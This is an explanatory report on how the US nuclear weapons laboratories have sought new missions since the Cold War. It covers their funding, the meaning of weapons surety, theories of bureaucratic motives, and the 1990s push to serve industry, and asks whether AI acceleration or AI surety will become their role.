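# How the US nuclear weapons laboratories have sought new missions since the Cold War, and whether AI for science is the next

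## The three weapons laboratories, who pays for them, and what surety means

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three US national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and assess each year whether the weapons in service remain sound. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns them along with 14 other national laboratories, most of which do civilian science and energy research. The three weapons laboratories also began doing defence projects for other agencies in the 1960s and energy research in the 1970s. The end of the Cold War in 1991 gave them a new reason to look for work beyond nuclear weapons, and their missions now include industrial research, climate, supercomputing and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

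Los Alamos, the first of the three laboratories, grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. Its engineering group, Z Division, took on ordnance, testing and assembly in 1945 and became a separate company, Sandia Corporation, in 1949. According to *A Brief History of Sandia's National Security Missions* (Drewien, O'Canna and Stikar, 2014), the split happened because the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, had grown uncomfortable with the engineering side of weapons work, and President Truman turned to the telephone company AT&T. Livermore was added in 1952 because the government wanted new ideas in nuclear design and a competitor for Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Evolving Mission of the NNSA Laboratories*.

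Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive. Sandia designs nearly everything around it, including the electronics that fire the weapon and the switches that stop it from firing. Mello (1996), a long-standing critic of the laboratories, wrote in *Livermore National Laboratory* that the explosive accounts for about 5 percent of a weapon's parts and Sandia's portion for the other 95 percent. Sandia's engineers must ensure that the weapon always works when the president orders it and never detonates otherwise, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons*.

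Responsibility for all this passed from the Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, to a short-lived energy research agency, and then to DOE in 1977. In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that now pays for and oversees the three laboratories.

### Government-owned, contractor-run

The government owns the sites, NNSA sets the objectives, and private contractors manage the work. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the Army Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract scientists. Los Alamos's operator, Triad National Security, is a partnership of the University of California and Texas A&M University systems and the research organisation Battelle, Defense Daily reported. Livermore's operator combines the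 University of California with the companies Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and Amentum, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

NNSA covers the contractor's costs and adds a fee that depends on a yearly grade. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, $59.8 million for Livermore's contractor depended on that grade. Nuclear weapons work accounted for 40 percent of the amount, site operations and leadership for 15 percent each, and global nuclear security, construction, and science and technology for 10 percent each. NNSA's goals for the contractor mention AI once, in one of three science and technology objectives, which calls for the "exploration, expansion, and implementation of artificial intelligence applications". None of the goals includes finding out whether an AI system is safe.

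That omission has limited significance because the fee is small. Livermore's contractor earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million for fiscal year 2025, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs. That is roughly 1.6 percent of what the laboratory spent on its work that year. The grade also doesn't seem to vary much. Sandia's contractor earned 92 percent of its available fee, according to NNSA's *SNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), and Livermore's earned 91 percent. A contractor has more to lose when its contract expires and NNSA decides whether to open it to competition. For the scientists, the programme money that pays their salaries probably matters most.

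### Four routes for money

Most of that money comes from NNSA's weapons account. Livermore's portion was $2.30 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *FY26 LLNL Laboratory Table* (2025).

Other DOE programmes contribute much less. They provided about 8 percent of the three laboratories' budgets in fiscal year 2014, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Most of that money came from the Office of Science, which funds basic research.

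The laboratories also do "work for others", which is research for paying sponsors outside DOE. DOE now calls it Strategic Partnership Projects, partly because some people found the old name faintly xenophobic. The Defense Department is the main customer and supplied 69 percent of this income across NNSA's sites in fiscal year 2013. According to Drewien and colleagues, a laboratory may not compete directly with private firms, and the work must fit NNSA's own missions without interfering with assigned programmes. Sponsors pay the full cost of each task, including overhead, but they rarely pay for buildings or major equipment, which belong to the weapons programme. The National Academies repeat a complaint that these agencies are "buying by the drink rather than investing in the vineyard."

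The three laboratories depend on outside sponsors to very different degrees. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) and exclude large construction projects. The DOE column covers the weapons account and DOE's other programmes.

| Laboratory | Paid by DOE | Work for others | Outside share | Self-chosen research |
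|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 3,823 | 278 | 7% | 227 |
| Livermore | 2,546 | 440 | 15% | 177 |
| Sandia | 3,438 | 1,405 | 29% | 265 |

The last column shows the fourth route, which works more like a tax than a source of income. DOE lets each laboratory add a uniform charge to all its work, including work for outside sponsors, and spend the proceeds on research it chooses, called laboratory-directed research and development. At Sandia's 2025 rate of 5.48 percent, a sponsor who buys a million dollars' worth of work pays about $55,000 towards projects that Sandia's own staff proposed. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires that at least 5 percent of the national security money a weapons laboratory gets from DOE go to this research, and the Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* caps the share of DOE funds at 6 percent.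 The three weapons laboratories spent $669 million on such research in 2025, two-thirds of the total for all 17 DOE laboratories.

The laboratories recently gained more freedom over this money. DOE used to review and approve every project before work began. Under the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order of August 2026, its local offices have to approve only a laboratory's programme as a whole. The order is part of a wider rewrite of laboratory rules, and Edwards (2026) reported in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* that DOE presents the rewrite as a way to let laboratories move faster without weakening safety and security. Projects must still serve DOE's missions and normally end within three years, and they may not top up work that a sponsor already funds. Even so, this spending is the first place to look for what a laboratory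 would do about AI without a sponsor's direction.

### Surety, reliability and acceleration

The Department of Energy's governing order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), defines surety as the "safety, security, and use control" of nuclear explosives and nuclear weapons. Safety concerns accidents, while security concerns theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Use control covers the devices and procedures that let authorised people use the weapon in good time but block or delay anyone else.

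A parked car can illustrate safety, security and use control. It is safe if it does not catch fire when a lorry backs into it, secure if a thief cannot break in or tow it away, and under use control if only the owner's key can start the engine. Reliability is a separate property, which is whether the car starts when the owner turns that key. A flat battery makes the car unreliable but does not make it more dangerous.

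For a nuclear weapon, reliability is the probability that it performs as its designers and the military intended. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, warns that safety "is not synonymous with reliability." Safety engineers study how things fail, while reliability engineers study what has to work. The two goals can conflict within a single component. Engineers enclose the parts that could set off a detonation behind a barrier against stray electricity. The only way through the barrier is a switch called a stronglink, which responds to one particular pattern of pulses and locks up if it receives any other. A modern weapon has two independent stronglinks, and a person must enter the pattern for one of them because the weapon does not store it. Near the stronglinks is a weaklink, a part without which the weapon cannot detonate. Engineers deliberately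 make the weaklink easier to break, so that a fire or crash disables the weapon before the stronglinks or the barrier fail.

DOE sets numerical limits on the risk of a premature nuclear detonation. Before anyone sends the enabling signals, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. When people handle a nuclear explosive, at least two independent safeguards must protect against every credible path to an accidental detonation. In the same order, DOE acknowledges that nobody can guarantee absolute prevention.

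The term sometimes has a broader meaning. An article in Sandia Lab News (1998) described surety as a way to make engineered systems safer, more secure and more reliable, and reported that Sandia had already applied its principles to nuclear reactors and the transport of nuclear materials. The narrow definition, which excludes reliability, is better for this report because the broader one would cover nearly all weapons engineering and nearly any improvement to an AI model.

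AI surety applies the narrow sense of surety to AI systems. It is work to determine whether an AI system is safe, secure and under authorised control. For example, a team that attacks a model to see whether it will reveal weapons information is doing AI surety. The closest official term is "system assurance", which the Department of Energy defines as justified confidence that a system works as intended and has no exploitable weaknesses. That term is broader because it includes reliability. The order gives no method for setting a one-in-a-million limit for a language model, and it is not obvious that anyone could set one.

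Acceleration means using AI to produce scientific, engineering or weapons results faster. Examples include a model that proposes new alloys and one that shortens the safety analysis of a stronglink. The second is easy to misclassify because the analysis serves the weapon's surety, but the AI is only the tool, and nobody has examined whether the AI itself is trustworthy. Some work both tests an AI system and speeds up results, as when engineers check an AI-based simulation so that weapons designers can rely on it. Budget records seldom show how to classify such work, so one has to ask what the sponsor would do if the simulation failed the check.

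### Diversification, conversion and a hard case

In 1992 two members of the Los Alamos Study Group, a local organisation critical of the laboratory, wrote a report on whether it could turn to civilian work, *The Conversion of Los Alamos National Laboratory to a Peacetime Mission* (Mello and Oberteuffer, 1992). The report uses "conversion" in its narrow sense, an orderly shift of a facility's focus from military to non-military tasks, and "diversification" to mean adding other work while keeping the core mission, nuclear weapons. The added work may be civilian or more defence work for a different customer. Diversification can be a step towards conversion but need not lead to it.

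They also described harsher kinds of conversion. A facility can close, and its workers may or may not find other jobs. It can also change both owner and task, as Walker Air Force Base in Roswell, New Mexico, did after 1965, when the town went through a severe slump and then filled the empty base with industry. They thought Los Alamos was trying to avoid these outcomes by promoting weapons work while marketing its skills for civilian research, and they judged the strategy "almost certain to fail." They were wrong about the institution, since Los Alamos is still open and cost DOE $3.8 billion to run in 2025. They were closer to right in expecting weapons work to prevail over civilian research, since outside sponsors pay for only 7 percent of the laboratory's work.

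Shares of the budget can mislead, though, because the share spent on weapons can fall when a laboratory adds other work, even if it cuts little weapons work. Drewien and colleagues show that weapons work made up nearly all of Sandia's operating costs until 1963 and dipped below half in the years after the Cold War. Sandia had diversified a great deal, but very little of this change was conversion from weapons work. When Drewien and colleagues wrote in 2014, weapons work still cost about $1 billion a year, and the other missions had roughly doubled the size of the laboratory.

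The distinction is harder to apply when a new programme uses the same staff and machines as the old one. Livermore's National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams at a pellet of hydrogen isotopes to set off a tiny thermonuclear explosion. Its backers intended it to help maintain the weapons stockpile, to advance fusion energy and to contribute to science. If a team of weapons physicists spent a month there on fusion energy, the people, the building and the laser would be the same as the month before, so an observer could not tell from them whether the laboratory had changed its mission.

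The month of fusion work counts as diversification, but it depends on a laser that the core weapons mission pays for. Mello, who opposed the project, thought no one would keep the laser running for energy research if the weapons money stopped. He considered defence the only purpose with political weight and doubted that the facility would win funds in open competition with other physics experiments. His hostility is a reason for caution, but NNSA's conduct since then fits his view on this point. In 2026, the outcomes on which it grades Livermore's contractor included progress on upgrading the laser. If the energy money stopped, the weapons experiments would presumably continue.

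Laboratory leaders have objected to any distinction between weapons work and other work. Paul Hommert, then Sandia's president, argued in 2011 that nuclear weapons and the laboratory's other security programmes have to be managed together and "cannot be thought of as separate". Several studies that the National Academies reviewed give this view some support. They found that outside projects help the laboratories recruit and keep the scientists whom the weapons programme needs. A project with no military content can therefore serve the core mission, and a long list of new missions is poor evidence that a laboratory's priorities have changed.

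AI raises the same difficulty. One group of staff can use one supercomputer both to train a model that shortens weapons calculations and to test that model for dangerous faults, and sponsors may pay for either task or both. Will the laboratories' role in AI be to speed up research or to make AI trustworthy, and can we tell which from their incentives?

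## The argument that survival incentives will decide the laboratories' role in AI

One answer starts from the laboratories' need for money and people. If sponsors pay more for AI that speeds up research than for work that tests AI, managers who need sponsors will supply the speed. The incentive argument sets this reasoning out in five premises:

1. Laboratory managers choose, among the missions open to them, those that secure money, staff and independence.
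2. The core mission, nuclear weapons, no longer secures these by itself.
3. Money and standing in AI go mainly to acceleration.
4. AI surety earns less and can slow the work that pays.
5. No law, sponsor's requirement or professional culture offsets this.

The argument's conclusion is that the weapons laboratories' role in AI will be acceleration rather than AI surety. A laboratory's role here means whichever of the two gets most of its AI staff and money and takes priority when they conflict. The conclusion could therefore be true even if a laboratory had a small team that attacks language models to find their faults.

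### What happens if a premise fails

If premise 1 is false and managers choose missions out of duty, they could put their best people on AI surety even though it pays badly. Knowing where the money goes would then not help anyone predict their choices.

Premise 2 gives managers a reason to look beyond weapons. A laboratory whose weapons budget covers its staff and buildings does not need AI sponsors and can afford some unprofitable work. It might still use AI to speed up weapons calculations, so the conclusion could come true anyway, but not because the laboratory needed to survive. Premise 2 was easier to believe around 2010. DOE's funding for the three laboratories fell by more than $300 million, or about 7.5 percent, between fiscal years 2006 and 2010, according to the National Academies' *Research Base and Evolution of the Mission*. The weapons budget is now growing fast, so this premise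 seems the easiest of the five to challenge.

In this argument, premise 3 determines which role the laboratories take. If Congress or the Defense Department paid more for testing AI models than for using them, the same managers with the same motives would turn their laboratories into AI inspection agencies.

Premise 4 is a separate claim from premise 3, because a laboratory with thousands of staff can accept both a large contract for acceleration and a small one for surety. Its managers have a reason to neglect surety only if it takes people away from better-paid work or if its findings can delay that work. For example, a test showing that an AI-based simulation is unreliable could delay every weapons analysis that relies on the simulation.

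Nuclear surety shows why the argument also needs premise 5. Stronglinks and weaklinks cost money and add parts that have to work. The laboratories build them anyway, because DOE's orders require it and because Sandia's engineers have made surety their profession. If DOE issued a comparable order for AI, the laboratories would do AI surety regardless of how much money it brought in, and premises 1 to 4 could all be true while the conclusion was false.

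The argument is weaker than it sounds because it depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. The premises are probably not independent, since a sponsor who cares only about speed makes both premise 3 and premise 4 more likely, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Even if the argument fails, the laboratories may still end up mainly doing acceleration for some other reason.

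### Four accounts of what managers want

Premise 1 draws on an older literature about why organisations take on work, whose writers disagree about what managers are trying to secure.

The economist Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the heads of government bureaus maximise their total budgets, provided the budget covers the cost of what they have promised. He argued that the things an official might want, including salary, reputation, power and ease of making changes, all rise with the budget. Even an official who cares little for money and wants to serve the public would therefore seek a bigger budget.

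In his model, a bureau offers its sponsor a whole programme for a lump sum, take it or leave it. His worked example has a sponsor who values each further unit of output a little less, at 200 minus the number of units already bought, while the average cost per unit is 75 plus a quarter of the number produced. A competitive industry would stop at 100 units and charge 10,000, because beyond that point another unit costs more than it is worth. The bureau keeps going. It uses the surplus value of the early units to pay for later ones, and stops only when total cost has used up everything the programme is worth to the sponsor:

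200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + Q²/4, so Q ≈ 167

The budget comes to about 19,400, nearly twice the competitive figure. The bureau produces too much, since its last unit costs 158 but is worth 33. Auditors checking its efficiency would find no fault, because it has no idle staff and wastes nothing in the ordinary sense.

Niskanen's model fits the laboratories' weapons programme most closely, because NNSA funds it as a broad programme from a yearly budget. Outside sponsors buy individual tasks and can stop when the next one isn't worth the price. Niskanen left organisations with several products and mixed sources of income for later work, so his model doesn't show how a weapons laboratory would divide its effort between acceleration and surety. He did expect officials to spend much of their time promoting their output by appealing to public "need" or military "requirement".

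He also changed his mind about what officials maximise. In his 1975 restatement, which adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians* summarises, they maximise the discretionary budget, roughly the money left after a bureau covers the minimum cost of its promised output. This matters for the laboratories because their managers complain about tight control of weapons money. One Sandia manager told the National Academies that his centre once had about 15 percent of its budget for discretionary investments and now had none. Congress tracked one $40 million programme under seven budget codes. A manager in that position might prefer a loosely specified AI programme to a larger weapons task with quarterly milestones.

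In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik wrote that organisations survive by acquiring and keeping resources, and run into trouble when the sources of those resources are not dependable, according to passages reproduced on the book site Douban. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes them as saying that an organisation's dependence makes outside control of its behaviour almost inevitable. According to a textbook account by Scott and Davis, managers can respond by growing, since size gives them a cushion against failure, or by keeping alternative suppliers. They can also use politics to change the conditions they face.

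On this account, the source of funding matters as well as the amount. Los Alamos depends on DOE for nearly all its money, so its managers might prefer a modest contract from a new customer to a larger increase from DOE, whereas Niskanen's original budget-maximiser would take the larger increase.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agencies always want to grow, and pointed to some that refused work that would have enlarged their budgets. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) recounts several of his cases. The Federal Bureau of Investigation resisted taking on narcotics, and the Navy and the Air Force neglected the transport of troops and equipment by sea and air. Wilson thought such tasks threatened an agency's "sense of mission", added costs and created new ways to fail. According to a reader's summary of his book on Goodreads, agency heads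 mostly want autonomy, and the Army worked for a separate Air Force in 1947 so that its own air arm would not swamp it.

Wilson's reasons have gaps. Ting objects that extra costs do not explain a refusal if the legislature is willing to pay them, and that fear of failure explains little unless we know how the legislature punishes failure. But the refusals are still hard to explain by budgets alone. Wilson's former student John DiIulio recalled in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) that Wilson also held that officials' choices "will reflect the full array of incentives operating on them", including workload, colleagues' expectations and their own convictions. If he was right, the professional culture that premise 5 dismisses is already one of the motives in premise 1. Sandia's engineers, who are trained to look for ways a weapon can go wrong, might take on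 AI surety because it is the kind of work they do.

The sociologist David Sills studied what happens when an organisation succeeds. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis existed to fight polio, and it raised $560 million in 20 years, according to Time's *Medicine*. In April 1955 its head, Basil O'Connor, announced that the Salk vaccine worked. When reporters asked what the foundation would do next, he said it was considering mental health, as the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in an oral history at Columbia University. He chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and Lasker did not know why. The foundation dropped polio from its name and was soon fighting another charity over the right to the new field.

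Sills finished his study as the vaccine arrived and predicted that the foundation would adapt, because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose charity. It was still thriving in 1967, according to the encyclopedia entry *Voluntary Associations*. Sociologists call an organization's move to a new goal "goal succession", and the same entry gives an example of it failing. The Townsend Organization, which campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression, turned to recreation and retail sales when the Depression ended, and its membership fell sharply.

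The polio case is an imperfect guide to the laboratories, because polio was nearly gone and nuclear weapons are not. It also suggests that an organisation looking for a new purpose has considerable choice, since O'Connor could apparently have gone into mental health. Goal succession is a reason to expect the laboratories to find new work, but little reason to expect that work to be acceleration.

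The four accounts lead to different expectations about AI:

| Account | What managers protect | If the weapons budget grows | If AI surety pays less but brings a new sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen | Size of the budget | They still seek AI money | They prefer acceleration |
| Pfeffer and Salancik | Dependable resources | They rely more on DOE and may look harder for others | They may take the surety work to rely less on DOE |
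| Wilson | Autonomy and a clear mission | They may refuse AI work that brings new overseers | They take it if it suits the staff and leaves them in control |
| Sills | A purpose that justifies the organisation | They have little need of a new purpose | They take it if staff adopt it as a cause |

Only Niskanen's budget-maximiser chooses acceleration simply because it pays more. He would do so even if he were already well funded, so a defender of the incentive argument could adopt Niskanen's view and give up premise 2. But the argument would then no longer be about survival, and every well-paid task that a laboratory turned down would count against it.

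### Other reasons to diversify

Laboratory managers may look for new work to keep scarce weapons skills in use, rather than to ensure the laboratories' survival. Early outside projects fit this explanation well, since they included radar and fuses, conventional explosives, and computer codes for studying how projectiles penetrate armour. According to the National Academies, such work let the laboratories keep more people with weapons skills than the weapons budget could support.

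One can distinguish this motive from survival by what managers do when weapons work picks up again. Managers who care about the skills should bring their specialists back and let the outside projects shrink, while those who want to protect the organisation should hire more people and keep both kinds of work. Managers who care about the skills should also be more willing to let another laboratory take over a speciality, because the skill would be safe even though their own laboratory would be smaller. Senior managers gave the National Academies examples of staff who had moved into weapons work, including astrophysicists who became weapon designers. But nobody had data on career paths in general, and the examples don't show how many of the people hired for other work ever made such a move.

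The National Academies describe laboratory leaders who gradually realised that weapons money would not sustain the staff they thought necessary, and who looked to other security problems for the rest of the funding. Another possible explanation is that sponsors asked for the work. In 1984 a review panel, the Nunn-Warner Blue Ribbon Group, recommended closer ties between the laboratories and the Defense Department, and a joint munitions programme followed. In 2010 the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence agreed a charter that recognised the laboratories' value to national security in general, but much of the change had already happened by then.

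To tell whether sponsors or survival incentives drive diversification, it helps to know who first proposed a project and what the laboratory did when the sponsor lost interest. If sponsors drive it, they should request the work before the laboratory pitches it, and the work should end when they stop asking for it. If survival incentives drive it, the laboratory should pitch early and look for another sponsor when the first one leaves.

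Even a complete set of letters might not settle the matter. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, 2009) describes a problem in most studies of government agencies. An agency that obeys perfectly and one that nobody can control look the same from outside, because nobody overrules either. A shrewd agency can also persuade politicians to want what it already wants. So a formal request from the Pentagon for an AI programme would be weak evidence that the idea began there. An investigator would need to know what laboratory staff had told the Pentagon in the preceding months.

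Scientists may also change a laboratory's direction by pursuing problems that interest them. Without explosive tests, weapons scientists cannot fully check their work by experiment, which makes the job less attractive to some recruits. Laboratory managers told the National Academies that they pursue fields such as astrophysics mainly to attract good people.

The research that the laboratories choose for themselves is the cleanest test of whether curiosity or survival motivates them. If curiosity does, some projects should be on subjects that no sponsor is likely to fund, and should continue without a sponsor, whereas if survival does, the projects should cluster around subjects that are about to attract funding. AI surety is a useful case because under premise 4 it brings in little money, yet many researchers would find it absorbing. A large amount of self-chosen research on it would be evidence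 for curiosity.

However, researchers have less room to follow their curiosity than they once had. Livermore used to have a separate fund for general weapons science, which supported much speculative work. The fund fell from more than 8 percent of the laboratory's budget in 1977 to nothing by 1997. The laboratory then used part of its money for research of its own choosing to fill the gap. A shortage of curiosity-driven AI projects might therefore be due more to limited discretionary funding than to a lack of curiosity.

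### The risk of circularity

Interesting work attracts staff, and staff are among the things that managers seek under premise 1. Keeping weapons skills in use and pleasing sponsors also help a laboratory survive. Any new project can therefore be explained as an attempt to survive. Taking on climate research can be explained as seeking money, refusing a contract as protecting independence, and paying for a speculative project as recruiting. If all three count as evidence for premise 1, nothing a laboratory does could count against it, and the premise does not help predict the laboratories' role in AI.

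Resource dependence theory can explain opposite behaviour by the laboratories. Zupo (2025), in *Eternal Hunger*, an undergraduate thesis article, applied Pfeffer and Salancik's version of the theory to Livermore. He argued that when the end of the Cold War threatened its resources, the laboratory sought more influence over weapons policy so that weapons work would continue. He acknowledged that he had not done the full set of tests for causation. In Scott and Davis's account, the same theory gives an organisation reason to find alternative suppliers, which for a weapons laboratory means diversifying. Both are sensible ways to deal with dependence, but if the theory is confirmed whether a laboratory stays committed to weapons work or moves away from it, neither outcome is strong evidence for the theory.

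A fair test has to define its terms in advance. It should judge which work was well paid from budgets and sponsors' plans that existed before the managers chose, since any mission that succeeds will look lucrative afterwards. The most informative choices are those in which money, staff and independence favour different options, because premise 1 does not rank them. Whether to accept a large AI programme under close White House supervision would be one such choice. The test should also include missions that the laboratories refused and organisations that failed to find new ones, because a study of survivors alone will always find that they did things that helped them survive.

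If survival is the motive, the laboratories should seek new missions when the weapons budget is threatened and lose interest when it recovers. But the defence projects of the 1960s came before weapons work slowed, which the National Academies date to the last quarter of the twentieth century. This is some evidence that survival was not the only motive even then.

For AI, the most damaging evidence against the incentive argument would be a laboratory delaying a well-funded acceleration programme because its own testers had found a fault, when no law or sponsor required it to test. The argument would fail whether the delay happened because managers put something above the money or because the laboratory's professional culture had the effect that premise 5 rules out.

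## The threat of decline after 1991 and the attempt to serve industry

The end of the Cold War is a good first test of premise 1 because it put the laboratories' core mission in doubt just as Congress was offering them money for a new mission, helping American industry compete.

Between fiscal years 1988 and 1993, funding for weapons research at the three laboratories fell by 22 percent after inflation, but their total funding hardly changed. The figures below, in millions of 1993 dollars, come from *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology at the time.

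| Laboratory | Weapons research, 1988 | Weapons research, 1993 | All funding, 1988 | All funding, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 344 | 273 | 1,065 | 1,105 |
| Livermore | 380 | 254 | 1,080 | 963 |
| Sandia | 530 | 450 | 1,289 | 1,350 |
| Total | 1,254 | 976 | 3,433 | 3,418 |

The 1993 total for weapons research includes about $84 million for joint projects with industry. Without that money the fall is nearly 29 percent. (The study's summary has a higher 1993 figure for Los Alamos, which looks like a misprint because it does not fit the detailed budget.)

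Clean-up work made up for the loss. The laboratories' spending from the weapons account on radioactive and chemical waste rose from about $42 million in 1988 to more than $350 million in 1993, not adjusted for inflation. Livermore got the least of this money and was the only one of the three whose total funding fell. The laboratories had more than 24,000 regular employees in 1993. The American Institute of Physics' *Galvin Panel Suggests Rescuing Labs from DOE Mismanagement and Excesses* (1995) put the number at about 22,800 in 1994, though the two counts may not be comparable.

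The threat was therefore mostly about the future. In 1993 nobody was designing a new US warhead, and the country had stopped testing the old ones. Arms treaties were due to cut the number of US weapons by 79 percent by 2003, according to *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), a report by a Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force under Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola. Managers also had a precedent to worry about, since cuts in the early 1970s had led to Sandia's first layoffs. The laboratories had grown by 58 percent in real terms between 1979 and 1992, so they must have looked like an obvious place to save money.

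### Proposals to shrink or merge the laboratories

In February 1992, George Brown, who chaired the science committee of the House of Representatives, proposed reorganising the laboratories. Los Alamos would take over all nuclear defence work, Sandia would verify arms treaties and specialise in working with industry, and Livermore would become a civilian laboratory. The yearly budget for weapons research, development and testing would fall by about half over four years, from nearly $3 billion. Brown complained that the laboratories were trying to keep as much defence work as they could "while also diversifying feverishly toward civilian missions".

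That July, by contrast, a task force advising the Secretary of Energy wanted the weapons laboratories to concentrate on nuclear defence and shrink accordingly. It even wanted to limit their other defence work, so that they would not rely on the Pentagon to maintain their size. But it suggested that Sandia might spend as much as 20 percent of its research budget on projects shared with industry, which seems to conflict with the rest of its advice.

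Others wanted an independent commission to decide which laboratories to cut, as one had done for military bases. *Department of Energy* (1995), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed having only one weapons laboratory among the options under debate. All this gave laboratory directors reason to think that the weapons budget might not protect their institutions for much longer.

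### How a cooperative agreement worked

The laboratories pursued the new mission mainly through cooperative research and development agreements, contracts under which a laboratory and an outside partner, usually a company, do research together. In 1986 Congress allowed government-run laboratories to sign these agreements, and in 1989 it extended that power to contractor-run laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories.

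The laboratory and the company first agreed on a problem that interested both and fitted the laboratory's mission, then wrote a joint statement of work and sought DOE's approval. The whole process took about seven and a half months on average at four DOE laboratories in the mid-1990s, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002). Once work began, each side typically paid its own scientists. The company could also give money to the laboratory, but the laboratory could not give money to the company.

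The laboratory and the company agreed in advance who would own the results. In general, whichever side made an invention owned it, and the other could license it. The partners could keep the information they produced confidential for up to five years. DOE also required the company to manufacture any resulting product substantially in the United States, or to show that the project would benefit the US economy another way.

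A company could instead pay a laboratory the full cost of research, under an arrangement called "work for others", and would then usually own any inventions. A cooperative agreement cost the company much less but gave it weaker rights to inventions.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies signed because they needed someone to share the risk of long-term research. The companies' own research spending had stopped growing after 1989, and many had gone deep into debt during the 1980s. The Galvin task force found that many of the projects concerned technologies that were of secondary importance to the company or that it could have obtained elsewhere, and that the government's subsidy was often very large compared with what the company put in.

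### What happened when Congress cut the money

In 1991, Congress began to set aside part of the weapons research budget for work with industry. The table gives GAO's figures for this funding, which went to the weapons laboratories and production plants, and for the number of agreements at the 12 DOE laboratories most active in such work.

| Fiscal year | Money set aside ($ millions) | New agreements | Agreements in force |
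|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 19 | – | – |
| 1992 | 49 | 164 | 194 |
| 1993 | 141 | 241 | 426 |
| 1994 | 206 | 393 | 762 |
| 1995 | 214 | 424 | 1,088 |
| 1996 | 100 | 250 | 1,111 |
| 1997 | 59 | 190 | 960 |
| 1998 | 56 | 196 | 838 |
| 1999 | 43 | 223 | 841 |
| 2000 | 15 | 128 | 800 |
| 2001 | 0 | 166 | 606 |

The agreements peaked in 1995 at more than $500 million a year, including the companies' contributions. Republicans had just won control of Congress, which phased out the special funding starting in fiscal year 1996. In March 1996, DOE closed its technology transfer office on Congress's instructions. Laboratory programme managers could still pay for agreements from their ordinary research budgets if they thought the work would help their programmes.

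Research managers mostly did not pay for the partnerships with industry, and agreements in force at the weapons laboratories fell by more than 60 percent. Laboratory and DOE officials told GAO that the managers doubted whether the partnerships helped maintain the stockpile or prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Sandia ended 18 agreements in fiscal year 2000 for lack of money.

Companies also dropped out, many of them when they learned they would have to cover some or all of the laboratory's costs. This partly supports the Galvin task force's suspicion about the subsidy. But at the same 12 laboratories, work-for-others contracts with companies and other non-federal customers rose from 350 in 1992 to 1,527 in 2001, when they brought in $147 million, so some customers evidently valued the laboratories enough to pay full price. Several laboratory managers thought the subsidised agreements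 had helped by introducing companies to what the laboratories could do.

### What the reviewers advised

The Office of Technology Assessment declined to predict whether the industrial mission would succeed, and said it would take a few years to find out. Its main worry was that "economic competitiveness" was too vague a goal. Senior laboratory officials also feared that, with such a vague goal, the laboratories would scatter their efforts and end up doing odd jobs for industry.

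GAO put much of the blame on DOE. It found that DOE ran the laboratories programme by programme and had never given them clear missions, while subjecting some of them to as many as 400 reviews a year. In 1994 GAO had also examined why DOE kept tight central control of the cooperative agreements. Officials cited the tradition of secrecy, earlier criticism of their oversight, and a wish to draw attention to the programme, partly to help justify its funding.

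The Galvin task force was the most hostile to the new mission. It wrote that industrial competitiveness "has no place as a stand-alone mission" and should be a by-product of work on national security, energy and the environment. It reasoned that developing useful products requires constant contact with customers, which the laboratories lacked in most industries. If companies supplied the missing knowledge by directing the research, they would be directing how public institutions spent public money. The task force saw more promise in working with industries that already served one of DOE's purposes, as with methods for simulating oil fields.

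It also criticised DOE for typically choosing a company's proposal without inviting competing ones, and for often judging success by the number of agreements signed, which doesn't show whether they produced anything. DOE's inspector general audited Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge, a civilian laboratory in Tennessee, and found that some statements of work were too unclear for DOE to judge a project's likely benefits.

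Reviewers disagreed about whether the laboratories should serve industry. A month after the Galvin task force reported, GAO told Congress, in testimony also titled *Department of Energy* (1995), that experts ranked commercial technology among the laboratories' top priorities, along with defence, energy and the environment. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, accepted most of the Galvin findings but called the advice on industry "my only quarrel".

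The task force's advice on Livermore was more threatening. Livermore had designed only four of the eleven types of weapon in the stockpile. The task force wanted it to transfer its work on nuclear materials to Los Alamos over five years, and its direct support of the stockpile to the other two laboratories as conditions allowed. Livermore would keep enough design expertise to work against the spread of nuclear weapons and to check Los Alamos's work for several years. After that, the task force thought, the government could get a second opinion without keeping two design laboratories.

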